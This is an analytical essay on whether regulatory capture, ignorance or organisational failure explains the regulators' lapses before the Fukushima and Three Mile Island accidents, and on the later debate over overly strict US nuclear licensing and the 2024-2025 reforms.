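TEPCO filed an interim report on Unit 5 in March 2008 and concluded that the unit was safe at 600 gal. NISA accepted that conclusion, although the report covered only the reactor building and seven of the many pieces of equipment that matter for safety. TEPCO filed similarly limited interim reports on the other units in 2009, then did little more. It had told NISA that the final report would come in June 2009, but it postponed the date internally to January 2016.

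TEPCO knew from its unfinished calculations that the plant would need considerable reinforcement to meet the guideline. By March 2011 it had done none of this work on Units 1 to 3, the three reactors that melted down. NISA also knew that the re-check was urgent and that TEPCO was late, but it treated the re-check as voluntary and allowed the delay.

The shaking on 11 March exceeded the new design figure. Nobody could enter the Unit 1 building to look for damage, so NAIIC said only that it could not rule out that the shaking had caused a small leak in the cooling system before the tsunami arrived. If the earthquake did no serious damage, the missing reinforcement made little difference to the accident.

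The re-check also covered tsunamis, and by its own account, TEPCO had left tsunami safety to the final report. Delaying that report therefore also delayed when TEPCO would have to show NISA how high a wave the plant could survive.

Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* describes the company's internal decisions using evidence from later criminal and civil trials that NAIIC did not have. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, where the ground stood at 10 metres. TEPCO's civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a sea wall. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the matter, and to keep the old assumption until the society answered. One of the engineers later testified that he "lost heart". The engineers' group manager saw the decision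 as "buying time".

NISA tolerated TEPCO's delay in this episode. There is little sign that TEPCO had to fight for it, because NISA had set no deadline it was prepared to enforce. NISA had no clear power to require backfitting, but it could still have asked publicly why a report was late.

### The engineering society's tsunami method

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating the highest tsunami that a nuclear plant should expect. TEPCO used it for Fukushima Daiichi, assuming that no large tsunami earthquake would start off the coast of Fukushima Prefecture. But in July 2002, Okuyama reports, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned that a tsunami-causing earthquake of around magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench between Sanriku and Boso, a stretch that includes Fukushima. The 15.7-metre calculation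 of 2008 was based on this warning.

NAIIC found that the electricity industry had been deeply involved in producing the society's method and that outsiders could not follow the procedure used to produce it. NISA adopted the method as the standard without examining its content.

Regulators everywhere borrow standards from professional societies, and the engineers who know most about coastal power plants often work for the companies that own them, so their involvement alone doesn't discredit the method. NISA's fault was to accept it without checking it, even though the companies that had helped write it would have to pay for any sea walls it required. Any check could have asked the fairly simple question of why the method left out the sea off Fukushima when another part of the same government had included it.

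NISA had other reasons to ask. By 2006, after joint study sessions, it and TEPCO both understood that a tsunami higher than the society's estimate could disable Fukushima Daiichi's seawater pumps and lead to core damage, and that one rising above the level of the site would cut off all power. They also recognised that nobody had good grounds for calling such a wave sufficiently unlikely. NISA gave its instructions about tsunamis behind closed doors and kept no records of them, so outsiders could not see how little was done in response.

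The commission also accused TEPCO of using probability selectively. To justify doing nothing, the company cited a low estimate of how often large tsunamis would occur, which NAIIC said came from an unfair procedure. It then declined to carry out a full probabilistic assessment of what a tsunami would do to the plant, saying the technique was too uncertain. If so, the technique was also too uncertain to justify inaction.

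This episode comes closest to cognitive capture. NISA's officials may have sincerely believed that they were applying the best available engineering, but the industry had helped to produce the standard they applied. NAIIC's criticism of the procedure does not establish that the utilities deliberately steered the society towards a low estimate, and Okuyama gives some reason to doubt that they did. One of TEPCO's own engineers expected that the society's new research would still find that a tsunami of a certain size could strike, and that the company would eventually have to build its defences.

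### Severe accidents and the American measures

In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that measures against severe accidents should remain voluntary. It reasoned that managing such an accident depends on the operator's technical knowledge and flexible responses, so regulations should not prescribe the details. This argument has some merit, since a rigid checklist would have been of limited use to operators working by torchlight in a flooded plant.

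NAIIC explains that because the measures were voluntary, the pumps, valves and vents that an operator would use in a severe accident did not have to meet the reliability standards for ordinary safety systems. The operator would need this equipment only after something had destroyed the stronger systems, and whatever had done that would probably have destroyed the weaker equipment first. The utilities also prepared only for severe accidents that began inside the plant, with an operator's mistake or a design fault, and not for those that began with an earthquake or tsunami, although Japan has many of both.

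Around 2010 the regulators, following practice abroad, began to move towards binding rules, and FEPC lobbied the regulators over them. The commission obtained the utilities' negotiating positions, in which they repeatedly demanded that the rules not cause trouble in lawsuits or lead to backfits that would reduce the operating rate of existing reactors. No binding rule was in force when the tsunami came.

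NAIIC also describes a related failure that fits its theory less well. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required every American nuclear plant to obtain equipment and train staff for the loss of all power. These measures became known as B.5.b, after a subsection of the NRC's order. NISA received the details but kept them to itself. The commission thought NISA might have prevented the accident by passing on the parts that were not sensitive and requiring similar preparations.

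In its 2012 interim paper on reforming its nuclear business, *福島原子力事故の総括および原子力安全改革プラン骨子（中間報告）*, TEPCO pointed out that B.5.b had no official public documentation because it concerned terrorism. The company also admitted that it lacked an adequate system for collecting and using safety improvements made abroad.

Unusually, NISA knew more than the companies it regulated, and FEPC could hardly have lobbied against a proposal its members had not seen. Secrecy and passivity explain NISA's silence better than industry pressure does. Still, an agency used to demanding improvements might have found a way to ask for portable generators without mentioning terrorism.

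### Why a new rule frightened both sides

The commission's case is most persuasive on motives, because it explains why intelligent people at both the utilities and the regulators resisted measures that now seem obviously worthwhile.

TEPCO feared that any rule based on new knowledge might force it to shut reactors for long periods to install the changes. Such a rule would also make it harder to maintain its earlier claims that the plants were safe, which could lose it lawsuits. Residents could go to court to stop a reactor. If the government had required every plant in 2010 to prepare for a blackout of several days, the residents' lawyer would have asked why a plant without those preparations had been safe enough to run the year before, and why it could keep running until the work was complete.

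The regulators would have faced the same question, since they had approved the plant. NAIIC found that they too prioritized avoiding lawsuits against plants they had already declared safe. So both sides defended the premise that existing reactors were fundamentally safe and tried to avoid, weaken or postpone any opinion, finding or rule that contradicted it.

TEPCO's internal risk management followed the same logic. Its managers did not list a severe accident as a risk for senior management to control, because they assumed that the nuclear division took care of safety. They did list the cost of safety measures, reactor shutdowns, defeat in court and loss of public trust. According to the commission, TEPCO concluded that new scientific findings about tsunamis could do more damage to its business, when it should have concluded that a flood was more likely than it had thought.

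The threat of lawsuits, which are supposed to keep regulators honest, gave Japanese officials a reason not to learn anything, because any safety improvement could serve as an admission that approved plants had not been safe enough. The effect depends on the regulator treating approval as a permanent verdict that a plant is safe. If approval had meant only that a plant met the standards of its day and would have to meet later ones too, a new rule would not have been an admission of past error.

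This explanation also complicates the charge of capture, because if the regulators had their own reasons to protect old approvals, they might have been lenient even without FEPC's lobbying. The two sides' interests coincided, so it is difficult to say how much of the result came from lobbying. NAIIC argued that the utilities had used their information and connections to "gut" the regulators, and that the shared premise took hold as they succeeded. But the shared premise could just as easily have come first and made the regulators easy to lobby.

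### NISA inside the ministry

METI, NISA's parent ministry, both supervised the electricity companies and promoted nuclear power. NAIIC traced the utilities' influence to this arrangement. TEPCO's dealings with NISA took place within the company's close relationship with METI. A NISA official who wanted to shut down a reactor would have been working against his own ministry's policy.

The clearest example is emergency planning. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began to revise its guidelines to bring in international standards for protecting residents after an accident. NISA objected because it thought the new standards would make residents more anxious and worried about their effect on a government-backed plan to burn recycled plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission could not persuade NISA and in effect shelved the change. It was about to resume the revision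 in earnest when the Fukushima accident happened.

The Kemeny Commission had found the same reluctance at the NRC, even though the US had separated the agency from the promotion of nuclear power, a step Japan had not attempted. But the Diet commission's summary of this dispute mentions no utility. NISA protected the nuclear programme on its own initiative, which suggests that an agency inside a ministry that promotes nuclear power may do so without being captured by utilities.

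Local and national government also created obstacles. After an earthquake near another TEPCO plant in 2007, NISA tried to prepare for a nuclear accident that coincided with a natural disaster. Other government bodies and some of the local authorities that hosted reactors objected to the burden, and NISA had not overcome their objections when such an accident happened in 2011.

The commission's conclusions do not rely on the rewards that older theories of capture look for, such as later jobs in the industry.

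### Testing the case for capture

The lobbying over severe-accident rules is the best episode for applying Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, because there is direct evidence of what the industry wanted.

One test for regulatory capture first requires an account of the public interest that critics could challenge. The Diet commission (NAIIC) based its account on defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets out five layers, and the last two cover severe accidents and emergency measures outside the plant. A witness from the Nuclear Safety Commission acknowledged that Japan covered only the first three. A critic could argue that the last two were not worth their cost in a country with well-run plants. But the regulators had begun to disagree with that argument by 2010, so the commission's standard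 was not just a product of hindsight.

A finding of capture also requires that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, which is harder to show. Severe-accident measures had been voluntary since 1991, so FEPC was defending an existing policy. The commission's summary says that the voluntary approach later gave the utilities an opening to lobby, but not that they obtained the 1991 decision by lobbying. One can count a blocked improvement as a shift, since standards abroad had advanced and Japan's had not, but that argument depends heavily on the comparison with other countries.

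The third part concerns action, intent and effect. FEPC acted, and its negotiating positions leave little doubt that it meant to protect the companies' interests. They mention lawsuits and operating rates, and the commission reports no matching concern about whether the proposed measures would work. The effect is uncertain, because regulators who started work on a rule around 2010 might well not have finished it by March 2011 even without opposition, and the utilities would then have needed time to comply.

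The evidence from this episode shows an attempt at capture and makes it plausible that the attempt succeeded. The case is still much stronger than the one against the NRC, where the Kemeny Commission found that a trade association had delayed a single requirement for instruments. The Japanese case also better meets the requirement that policy bend "consistently or repeatedly". The blackout guideline, the seismic re-check, the tsunami method and the severe-accident rules all came out in the utilities' favour over about twenty years, under two different regulators. Each outcome has a possible innocent explanation, but it is somewhat unlikely that all four explanations are true.

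It is unclear from these episodes whether the utilities captured the regulators through pressure or through shared belief. The lobbying over severe accidents looks like pressure, and the tsunami method looks like dependence on the industry's knowledge. In the blackout episode, the regulator acted without being pressed. "Capture" describes all three only if it means that officials had stopped testing what the utilities told them, and the commission has strong evidence that they had.

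### What the commission wanted changed

NAIIC made seven recommendations. Those on crisis management and on help for residents do not bear on capture. The others try to put more eyes on the relationship between regulators and utilities:

- The Diet would set up a permanent committee to supervise the nuclear regulator, advised by experts independent of both the utilities and the government.
- The government would make rules for its contacts with the utilities and require disclosure of them, and the Diet would lead an audit of the utilities with the power to inspect their premises.
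- A new regulator would be independent of the promotional ministries, the utilities and politicians. It would keep minutes of its negotiations with all three and in principle publish them, and it would keep utilities out of its decisions.
- The law would put the health and safety of the public first, and the regulator would have a duty to keep the rules up to date with new knowledge.
- The Diet would appoint further independent commissions for questions that remained open.

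The new regulator was also to recruit internationally competent staff and apply a "no-return rule" without exceptions, barring officials from returning to the ministries promoting nuclear power that they had come from. An official who expects to return to METI in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) later in 2012.

The commission wanted new rules to apply to existing reactors as a matter of principle, a practice known as backfitting. It also saw that if every new rule might close old plants, utilities and regulators would have even more reason to prevent new rules. So it asked for the law to state clearly when an old reactor must close and when a second-best measure would do. A utility could then accept a rule without putting its whole fleet at risk, and officials could issue one without implying that every plant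 they had approved was unsafe.

The commission warned that changing the regulator's people or name would not prevent another accident. By law, the cabinet must report to the Diet each year on the measures it has taken in response to the commission's report. The Cabinet Office's *令和２年度 東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会の報告書を受けて講じた措置（概要資料）* summarizes the cabinet's report for the 2020 financial year. It notes that the permanent committee, the further independent commissions and part of the monitoring of utilities were recommendations to the Diet itself.

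## The case that ignorance and organisation explain the failures better than capture

NAIIC's charge of capture assumes that Japan's regulators would have been stricter if the utilities had left them alone. Others who investigated the same accident gave reasons to doubt this. They said officials lacked the staff, skills and legal powers to assess the risk of a severe accident, and already shared the utilities' belief that one would not happen in Japan. If officials already agreed with the utilities, the utilities' lobbying would have changed little.

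The argument fits the United States at least as well, because the Kemeny Commission found that the regulator was badly organised and that industry had done very little to make it lenient. If the argument is right about both countries, stricter rules on contact with companies would not have prevented either accident, but more engineers and a habit of testing old assumptions might have.

### Too few people and too little power

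The fullest version of this argument came from the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which Japan's cabinet set up in May 2011. Yotaro Hatamura, a retired University of Tokyo professor who studied how failures happen, chaired it. The committee interviewed 772 people for a total of about 1,479 hours, always with their consent, and ministry officials made up much of its secretariat.

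In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the closing chapter of its July 2012 final report, the committee said NISA never got to its long-term work. NISA's officials knew that Japan's rules on severe accidents lagged behind international standards. But they had to deal with TEPCO's falsified records in 2002, concerns about the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after an earthquake in 2007, and the seismic re-check of every other plant. They could spare only a few people for exchanges with foreign regulators. The committee added that the whole Japanese administration was short of staff, so NISA's shortage need not have been deliberate.

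NISA was also slow. It asked the national disaster council to consider combined nuclear and natural disasters only three days before the earthquake.

The technical tools had gaps too. Engineers use probabilistic safety assessment to estimate how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor core. As the committee explained in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, the only established form of this assessment for events outside the plant covered earthquakes. Official forecasts of earthquakes and tsunamis relied mostly on well-recorded events from the last 400 years or so, so they left out those that recur every 500 to 1,000 years. The panel that spent five years revising the seismic guideline had no tsunami specialist, and could easily have overlooked the hazard without any pressure from industry.

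According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, a private inquiry found that the utilities had far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies overseeing them. The civil service preferred generalists to specialists, which made it hard for an agency to build up expertise. NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission also had no clear division of labour, so neither was plainly responsible for a missed problem. The journalist Yoichi Funabashi launched the inquiry through a new think tank, and its members interviewed more than 300 people, although TEPCO's top executives refused to take part.

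Japanese law also limited NISA by fixing the type and frequency of inspections, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 assessment. Inspectors could enter plants only at certain times and had little freedom to look beyond the prescribed checks. When utilities carried out their safety reviews every ten years, they did not have to reconsider external hazards such as tsunamis.

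All this helps explain NISA's failures, but it does not rule out capture, because even an overworked agency chooses what to postpone, and NISA postponed the work that would have cost the utilities most.

The Cabinet committee also did little to look for capture. *Lessons From Fukushima* criticises it for leaving out the close ties between agencies and utilities. The revision of the emergency-planning guidelines shows how much this could matter. NAIIC found that NISA had resisted the new international standards partly because they might alarm residents. In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the Cabinet committee attributed the same outcome to the two agencies' failure to work out the conditions for an effective evacuation zone. Both explanations could be true, but the second sounds like the reason an agency would give for itself, and a committee that looks no further will usually conclude that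 the problem was a lack of preparation.

### The safety myth

A lack of staff cannot explain why so few people thought the missing work was urgent. The private commission attributed this lack of urgency to the "safety myth", the belief that a serious nuclear accident in Japan was inconceivable. It traced the belief to the 1950s, when the government began to promote nuclear power as a "dream energy". Officials later dismissed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as irrelevant because they considered Japan's technology superior, and treated a 1999 accident at Tokaimura as a problem for the company involved. Towns had to be willing to host reactors, and a large evacuation drill would have suggested to them that a serious accident was possible.

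The IAEA reached a similar conclusion but called the belief a "basic assumption". The term comes from the study of organisations, where it means a belief so familiar that members of a group hold it without noticing. Because they have never put it into words, they are unlikely to argue about it. On this account, NISA did not challenge TEPCO because both took for granted that the plants' design would cope.

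Two of the IAEA's observations support this view better than the general talk of culture does. TEPCO's accident plans assumed that power would soon return and that only one reactor would be in trouble, and the IAEA judged this approach to be in line with typical international practice at the time. Japanese utilities could not have lobbied the rest of the world into the same mistake. (The Americans had by then ordered their own plants to prepare for losing all power, though because of terrorism.)

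The findings of an IAEA review mission to Japan in 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident, also suggest that NISA was independent but complacent. The mission concluded that NISA made its decisions independently of the energy agency to which it was attached, although the reviewers wanted the law to make that independence clearer. They noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents beyond the design basis, because the authorities considered preventive measures sufficient.

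This is evidence against capture, but it isn't very strong. The mission was judging NISA's independence from a promoter inside the government, whereas NAIIC's accusation was mainly about the utilities. Visiting reviewers were unlikely to have seen the negotiating positions that NAIIC later obtained from the utilities. The IAEA also has a stake, since its statutory objective is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy". And the mission suggested that Japan make rules for severe accidents, so NISA had notice of the gap from 2007, but the IAEA says the suggestion led to no further effort.

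The sincerity of the belief is also doubtful. The IAEA itself reports that in some cases officials left regulations alone or avoided complex drills because they worried that the public might otherwise conclude that the plants were unsafe. People do not worry about protecting an assumption they hold unconsciously, so at least some officials must have known that they were maintaining a claim.

The private commission's definition of the safety myth, quoted in Suzuki (2026), *Creating the “shape of this country”*, describes two layers: a social taboo on discussing nuclear disaster and, underneath, the interests of the "nuclear power village". This is the Japanese name for the politicians, officials, companies and engineers who promoted the technology. Suzuki analysed the myth for the original commission and chaired its successor, according to the Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation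 Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. On this definition, too, the myth is a poor alternative to capture as an explanation, because people believed in safety partly because the belief was useful to somebody.

Suzuki describes regulatory capture as operators controlling their regulator because they know more than it does. If that is right, the gap in resources is how capture happens. Carpenter and Moss would also require that the companies deliberately used their advantage to shift policy. The dispute between the two explanations is therefore partly about facts and partly about what "capture" means. If an investigator found that NISA had believed TEPCO because it could not check TEPCO's figures, the investigator could call this ignorance or cognitive capture, depending on whether TEPCO had meant to exploit the situation.

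Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who briefly led the private commission before he chaired the Diet's commission (NAIIC), presented the shared belief as a national one. In his opening message to NAIIC's English summary, he traced the disaster to habits of Japanese culture such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same.

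The obvious objection to this explanation is that it excuses the institutions. If anyone would have acted as NISA's officials did, there is little point in asking why they accepted a late report or who persuaded them to. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his commission's work, which blames particular organisations for particular decisions. It is too broad for the evidence as well. American regulators, who presumably had different habits, also neglected emergency planning for fear of alarming the public, and TEPCO's own civil engineers had wanted to build tsunami defences.

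### Accidents that no regulator could rule out

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after Three Mile Island, made a more general argument that would apply to any regulator. He argued that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. In such systems the parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system.

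Three Mile Island fits this description well. Several fairly minor faults, such as the stuck valve and the misleading light, together led trained operators to turn down the emergency cooling. A stricter NRC might have fixed any one of these faults, but on Perrow's view another combination would eventually have caused an accident.

Fukushima fits Perrow's account less well. The accident at one reactor did hamper work on its neighbours, which is the kind of interaction he had in mind. But the meltdowns began when sea water flooded the rooms that held the generators and switchgear. This single cause was easy to understand, and anticipating it didn't require foreseeing a strange combination of faults.

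A regulator that approves a reactor is in effect certifying that a catastrophic failure will be extremely rare, and John Downer argues that no assessor can establish such high reliability. Operating experience alone is not enough. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is e^(−rT). Suppose a fleet has run for 400 reactor-years, roughly the American total by 1979, without a core meltdown. Setting e^(−400r) equal to 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 0.0075, so the record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates worse than about one meltdown every 130 reactor-years. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the fleet would have to run for about three million reactor-years without a meltdown.

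Assessors therefore calculate the risk by breaking the plant into parts, estimating how often each part fails, and combining the estimates. The result depends on assumptions, such as that two backup generators will not fail for the same reason, but a single flood can disable both. An independent regulator with excellent engineers would face the same difficulty.

If Perrow and Downer are right, a regulator free of industry influence would probably have approved both plants. This seems plausible for the original permits. Fukushima Daiichi was first designed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on the highest wave measured at a port 40 kilometres to the south after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. An honest official in 1966 had little reason to reject that figure.

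But NAIIC's case is mostly about what happened later, when evidence against the old assumption arrived and nobody acted on it. A regulator that cannot prove a plant is safe may still be able to recognise a calculation showing that the plant would flood. If Downer is right, the regulator has even more reason to take such a calculation seriously, because it has so little solid evidence that the plant is safe.

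### What TEPCO and NISA knew before 2011

In its own inquiry, TEPCO went further than the other investigators and denied that there had been anything to recognise. Eight of its employees ran the inquiry, and in their June 2012 report they maintained that nobody could have anticipated a tsunami of that size and that the company's safety measures had passed government inspection. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, the professor who led the outside panel meant to verify their work admitted that "we were just hired by TEPCO" and that the panel had no authority. After public criticism, TEPCO gave up many of these claims in late 2012 and early 2013.

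The Cabinet committee was otherwise inclined to blame limited capability, but in *Wrap-up and Recommendations* it rejected the defence outright. It thought the loss of almost all power was beyond TEPCO's assumptions only because the company had excluded it without good grounds. About two weeks before the tsunami, staff at Fukushima Daiichi had practised for an earthquake that cut off outside power and left the emergency generators unable to start, though in the exercise the generators came back after a while. In 2002 TEPCO had also written, without giving a source, that events would develop slowly after a loss of all alternating current.

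The record of warnings is the best test of the ignorance explanation, since an agency that is merely ignorant should change course once it is informed. TEPCO and NISA had agreed by 2006 that a wave higher than the site would cut off all power. That year, according to the private commission, TEPCO's own nuclear engineers presented a simulation of a larger tsunami than the company had planned for, and senior managers dismissed it as "academic". In 2008, TEPCO calculated one wave height above 15 metres and another, from a model of the tsunami of 869, above 9 metres. It reported results from its test calculations to NISA in August and September 2009, and again in March 2011, days before the accident, but NISA did not ask it to build anything.

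TEPCO had technical objections to both figures. The higher one came from a model of an earthquake about 200 kilometres to the north, moved to the sea off Fukushima, and the lower one relied on unfinished research. These objections were scientifically fair, but they didn't justify the regulator doing nothing, because the possible damage was enormous and the figures could as easily have been too low as too high. Eighteen months was too short to build a large sea wall, but probably long enough to buy mobile generators and seal some doors.

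So ignorance in the ordinary sense doesn't explain NISA's behaviour after 2006. A weaker version of that explanation remains possible, in which officials received the figures but could not take them seriously, much as GAO thought the NRC had known of its deficiencies and not considered them important. This is hard to tell apart from deference to TEPCO, since in both cases officials read the figures and don't act on them. Internal notes on why NISA didn't pursue the matter might have settled the question, but it kept no records of its instructions about tsunamis.

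NISA's failure to give NAIIC evidence until the commission compelled it is only a weak sign of capture. It looks more like concealment than ignorance, but an agency under investigation may resist handing over its files because they would show incompetence.

### What the Onagawa plant shows

The Onagawa plant, further north on the same coast as Fukushima Daiichi, came through the same earthquake and tsunami without a meltdown. NISA regulated both plants, but Onagawa belonged to another utility, Tohoku Electric, which had built it on higher ground.

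The comparison counts heavily against Kurokawa's appeal to culture, because the people who built Onagawa were Japanese too. It also weakens TEPCO's defence, although a company can choose a higher site without forecasting the 2011 wave exactly. It is weaker evidence about capture. Whether NISA was captured by the utilities or merely ignorant or overworked, it would have left the choice of defences largely to each company, and some companies would have chosen better than others. All the comparison shows about NISA is that safety on that coast depended on decisions it did not control.

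Investigators disagree about how much credit Tohoku Electric deserves. NAIIC thought that the Onagawa and Tokai Daini plants had escaped a major accident by "lucky coincidence", because their preparations for a tsunami were also inadequate. Kobayashi (2026), in *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency*, instead credits information sharing and logistics at Onagawa and at Fukushima Daini. Fukushima Daini belonged to TEPCO, and the tsunami damaged it too, but its reactors did not melt down. The same company, under the same regulator, therefore had a disaster at one site and narrowly avoided one at another about 12 kilometres down the coast. Neither capture nor the safety myth can explain that difference. Differences in the sites, the surviving equipment and the emergency work must have mattered a good deal.

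### What a verdict on foreseeability can settle

A Japanese criminal court found TEPCO's managers not criminally liable because, in the words Suzuki quotes, it did not recognise that "the possibility of a huge tsunami could have been predicted". The verdict can be consistent with the inquiries' findings because the court was asking a narrower question. A prosecutor has to prove what particular people could have predicted and were bound to prevent, whereas an inquiry can conclude that a warning deserved a precaution even if the warning might have turned out to be wrong.

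Suzuki takes the ruling to mean that TEPCO had no legal obligation to prepare for such a wave, so its failure to prepare was not illegal. If he is right, the verdict is not evidence against capture. The regulators had adopted a tsunami method that the industry helped to write, and had never enforced the re-check that would have tested it. If the utilities caused that leniency, they are also partly why TEPCO had no such obligation, which later protected its managers in court.

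A claim for damages against the state would also raise the question of whether an order from the regulator, NISA, would have kept the water out. A court could decide that a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would have been too low for the real one, and dismiss the claim without asking why NISA gave no order.

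## The case that nuclear approval became too strict

The inquiries into both accidents blamed regulators for asking too little of nuclear plants. Many supporters of nuclear power think overly strict regulation has been the bigger failure since 1979, at least in the United States. They say the NRC demanded so much that companies stopped building reactors, and the country burned coal and gas instead.

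The argument starts with the incentives of the official who licenses reactors. If she approves one that later melts down, a commission will question her under oath. But nobody will hold an inquiry if she delays a safe reactor until the utility gives up and builds a coal plant, even though the smoke may kill people every year. Every safety requirement addresses some conceivable accident, so she takes a risk if she removes one but not if she adds one, and the requirements accumulate.

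Jack Devanney, an engineer who helped found a reactor company, blames overly strict regulation on the separation of regulating nuclear power from promoting it. While the Atomic Energy Commission did both, he argues, American plants produced some of the cheapest electricity ever. France built most of its reactors while its safety office was part of the industry ministry and the state utility in effect set its own standards. Japan built about 60 reactors, in under four years each on average, while NISA or its predecessors were part of the ministry responsible for energy supply. All three countries later created regulators concerned only with safety, and he says stagnation was bound to follow. When his group asked Indonesian regulators to compare the dangers of nuclear power and coal, one answered, "My job is to make nuclear power as safe as possible." Devanney would prefer to have a market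 set the balance between power and safety through a compensation scheme. If a bureaucracy must set it, he wants one agency to be responsible for both.

He is right that a regulator with only a safety mandate has no reason to count the harm from coal. His history is less convincing. He says the early American and French plants harmed no member of the public but doesn't say the same of Japan, where the arrangement he praises ended with the Fukushima accident. By his own account, France completed the separation in 2006, after it had almost finished replacing fossil fuels, so the change can't explain much of the slowdown there.

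### Costs before and after Three Mile Island

President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the case by comparing reactor approvals before and after 1978. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since, and only two of those had entered commercial operation by the time of the order. But the same figures show that companies obtained permission for other reactors and did not bring them into operation. Utilities had also begun cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident, when growth in electricity demand slowed in the mid-1970s.

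Construction costs in America had also started to climb before the accident at Three Mile Island. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Among American reactors begun between about 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, the cost per kilowatt nearly tripled. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident generally cost even more, though the figures vary enormously. Nordhaus co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, so he had no obvious reason to excuse the regulator. Other researchers objected that ignoring interest leaves out much of the cost of delay, which was severe when interest rates rose around 1980.

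Costs began rising under the old promotional agency, which is a problem for Devanney's argument. Regulation may still be partly to blame, because officials were adding requirements throughout the 1970s, for example after the Browns Ferry fire. Some of the early plants also cost more to build than their buyers paid, because General Electric and Westinghouse had sold them at fixed prices and absorbed the losses.

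Construction times show a similar pattern. Many plants that opened in the early 1970s took five or six years to build, and many that opened in the 1980s took more than ten. But even before the accident, about eight years passed between the construction permit and the operating licence for Unit 2 at Three Mile Island.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants had been up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. The effect of regulation is hard to separate from other causes, though, because supervision costs more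 when inspectors want extra paperwork or a rule changes halfway through a job.

Nuclear power has also faced obstacles other than licensing. The NRC took about four years to license the two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and approved them in 2012. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, after construction problems and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, their designer. A faster licence would have saved a few years at most. Cheap gas has hurt even plants that were already licensed. NBC Los Angeles, in *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, reports that a dozen reactors shut in recent years while the industry struggled to compete with gas.

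Regulation therefore probably explains a substantial share of the increase, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause. It is also hard to tell how much the extra requirements improved safety. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. By the same arithmetic used for the record before 1979, this rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one meltdown every 1,500 reactor-years. The true rate could be one in 2,000 or one in 100,000, so the record doesn't show whether the rules were excessive or necessary.

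### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 order

Congress made the first big change in law with the *Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act of 2024* (the ADVANCE Act), which had broad support in both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The agency still had to give reasonable assurance that the public was adequately protected.

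The Act also set a timetable for the easier cases. If a company applies to build a design like one the NRC has already approved, on or beside a site that has had a commercial reactor, the NRC should decide within 25 months of accepting the application. This applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and if the NRC runs more than 90 days late, it has to explain the delay to Congress. Other provisions lowered hourly fees for advanced reactors and let the NRC hire up to 210 specialists outside the usual civil service rules. The chairman may pay bonuses of up to $25,000 for exceptional work, which can include leading a timely licensing review.

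It was unclear how far the NRC could weigh benefits when it decided a case. The agency contended that it had no authority to do so, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*. Under its new mission statement, as quoted by Nucleation Capital, an investor in nuclear companies, the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

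The 2025 order went much further. It told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The NRC would have at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor, however unfamiliar the design, and 12 months to decide whether an existing one could keep running. Only delays caused by the applicant would pause these deadlines, and caps on hourly fees would enforce them. The Kemeny Commission had also wanted deadlines, but for resolving safety problems.

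The order also suggested that the NRC's long reviews served to maximise its fees, but this is doubtful because Congress sets the agency's budget. Annual charges on licensees cover most of the budget that hourly fees don't, so a slow review mainly shifts costs from licensees as a group to the applicant.

White House control grew at the same time. A February 2025 order let the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, oversee rulemaking at previously independent agencies, as Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) explain in *Fission for Algorithms*. The May order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations with that office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body.

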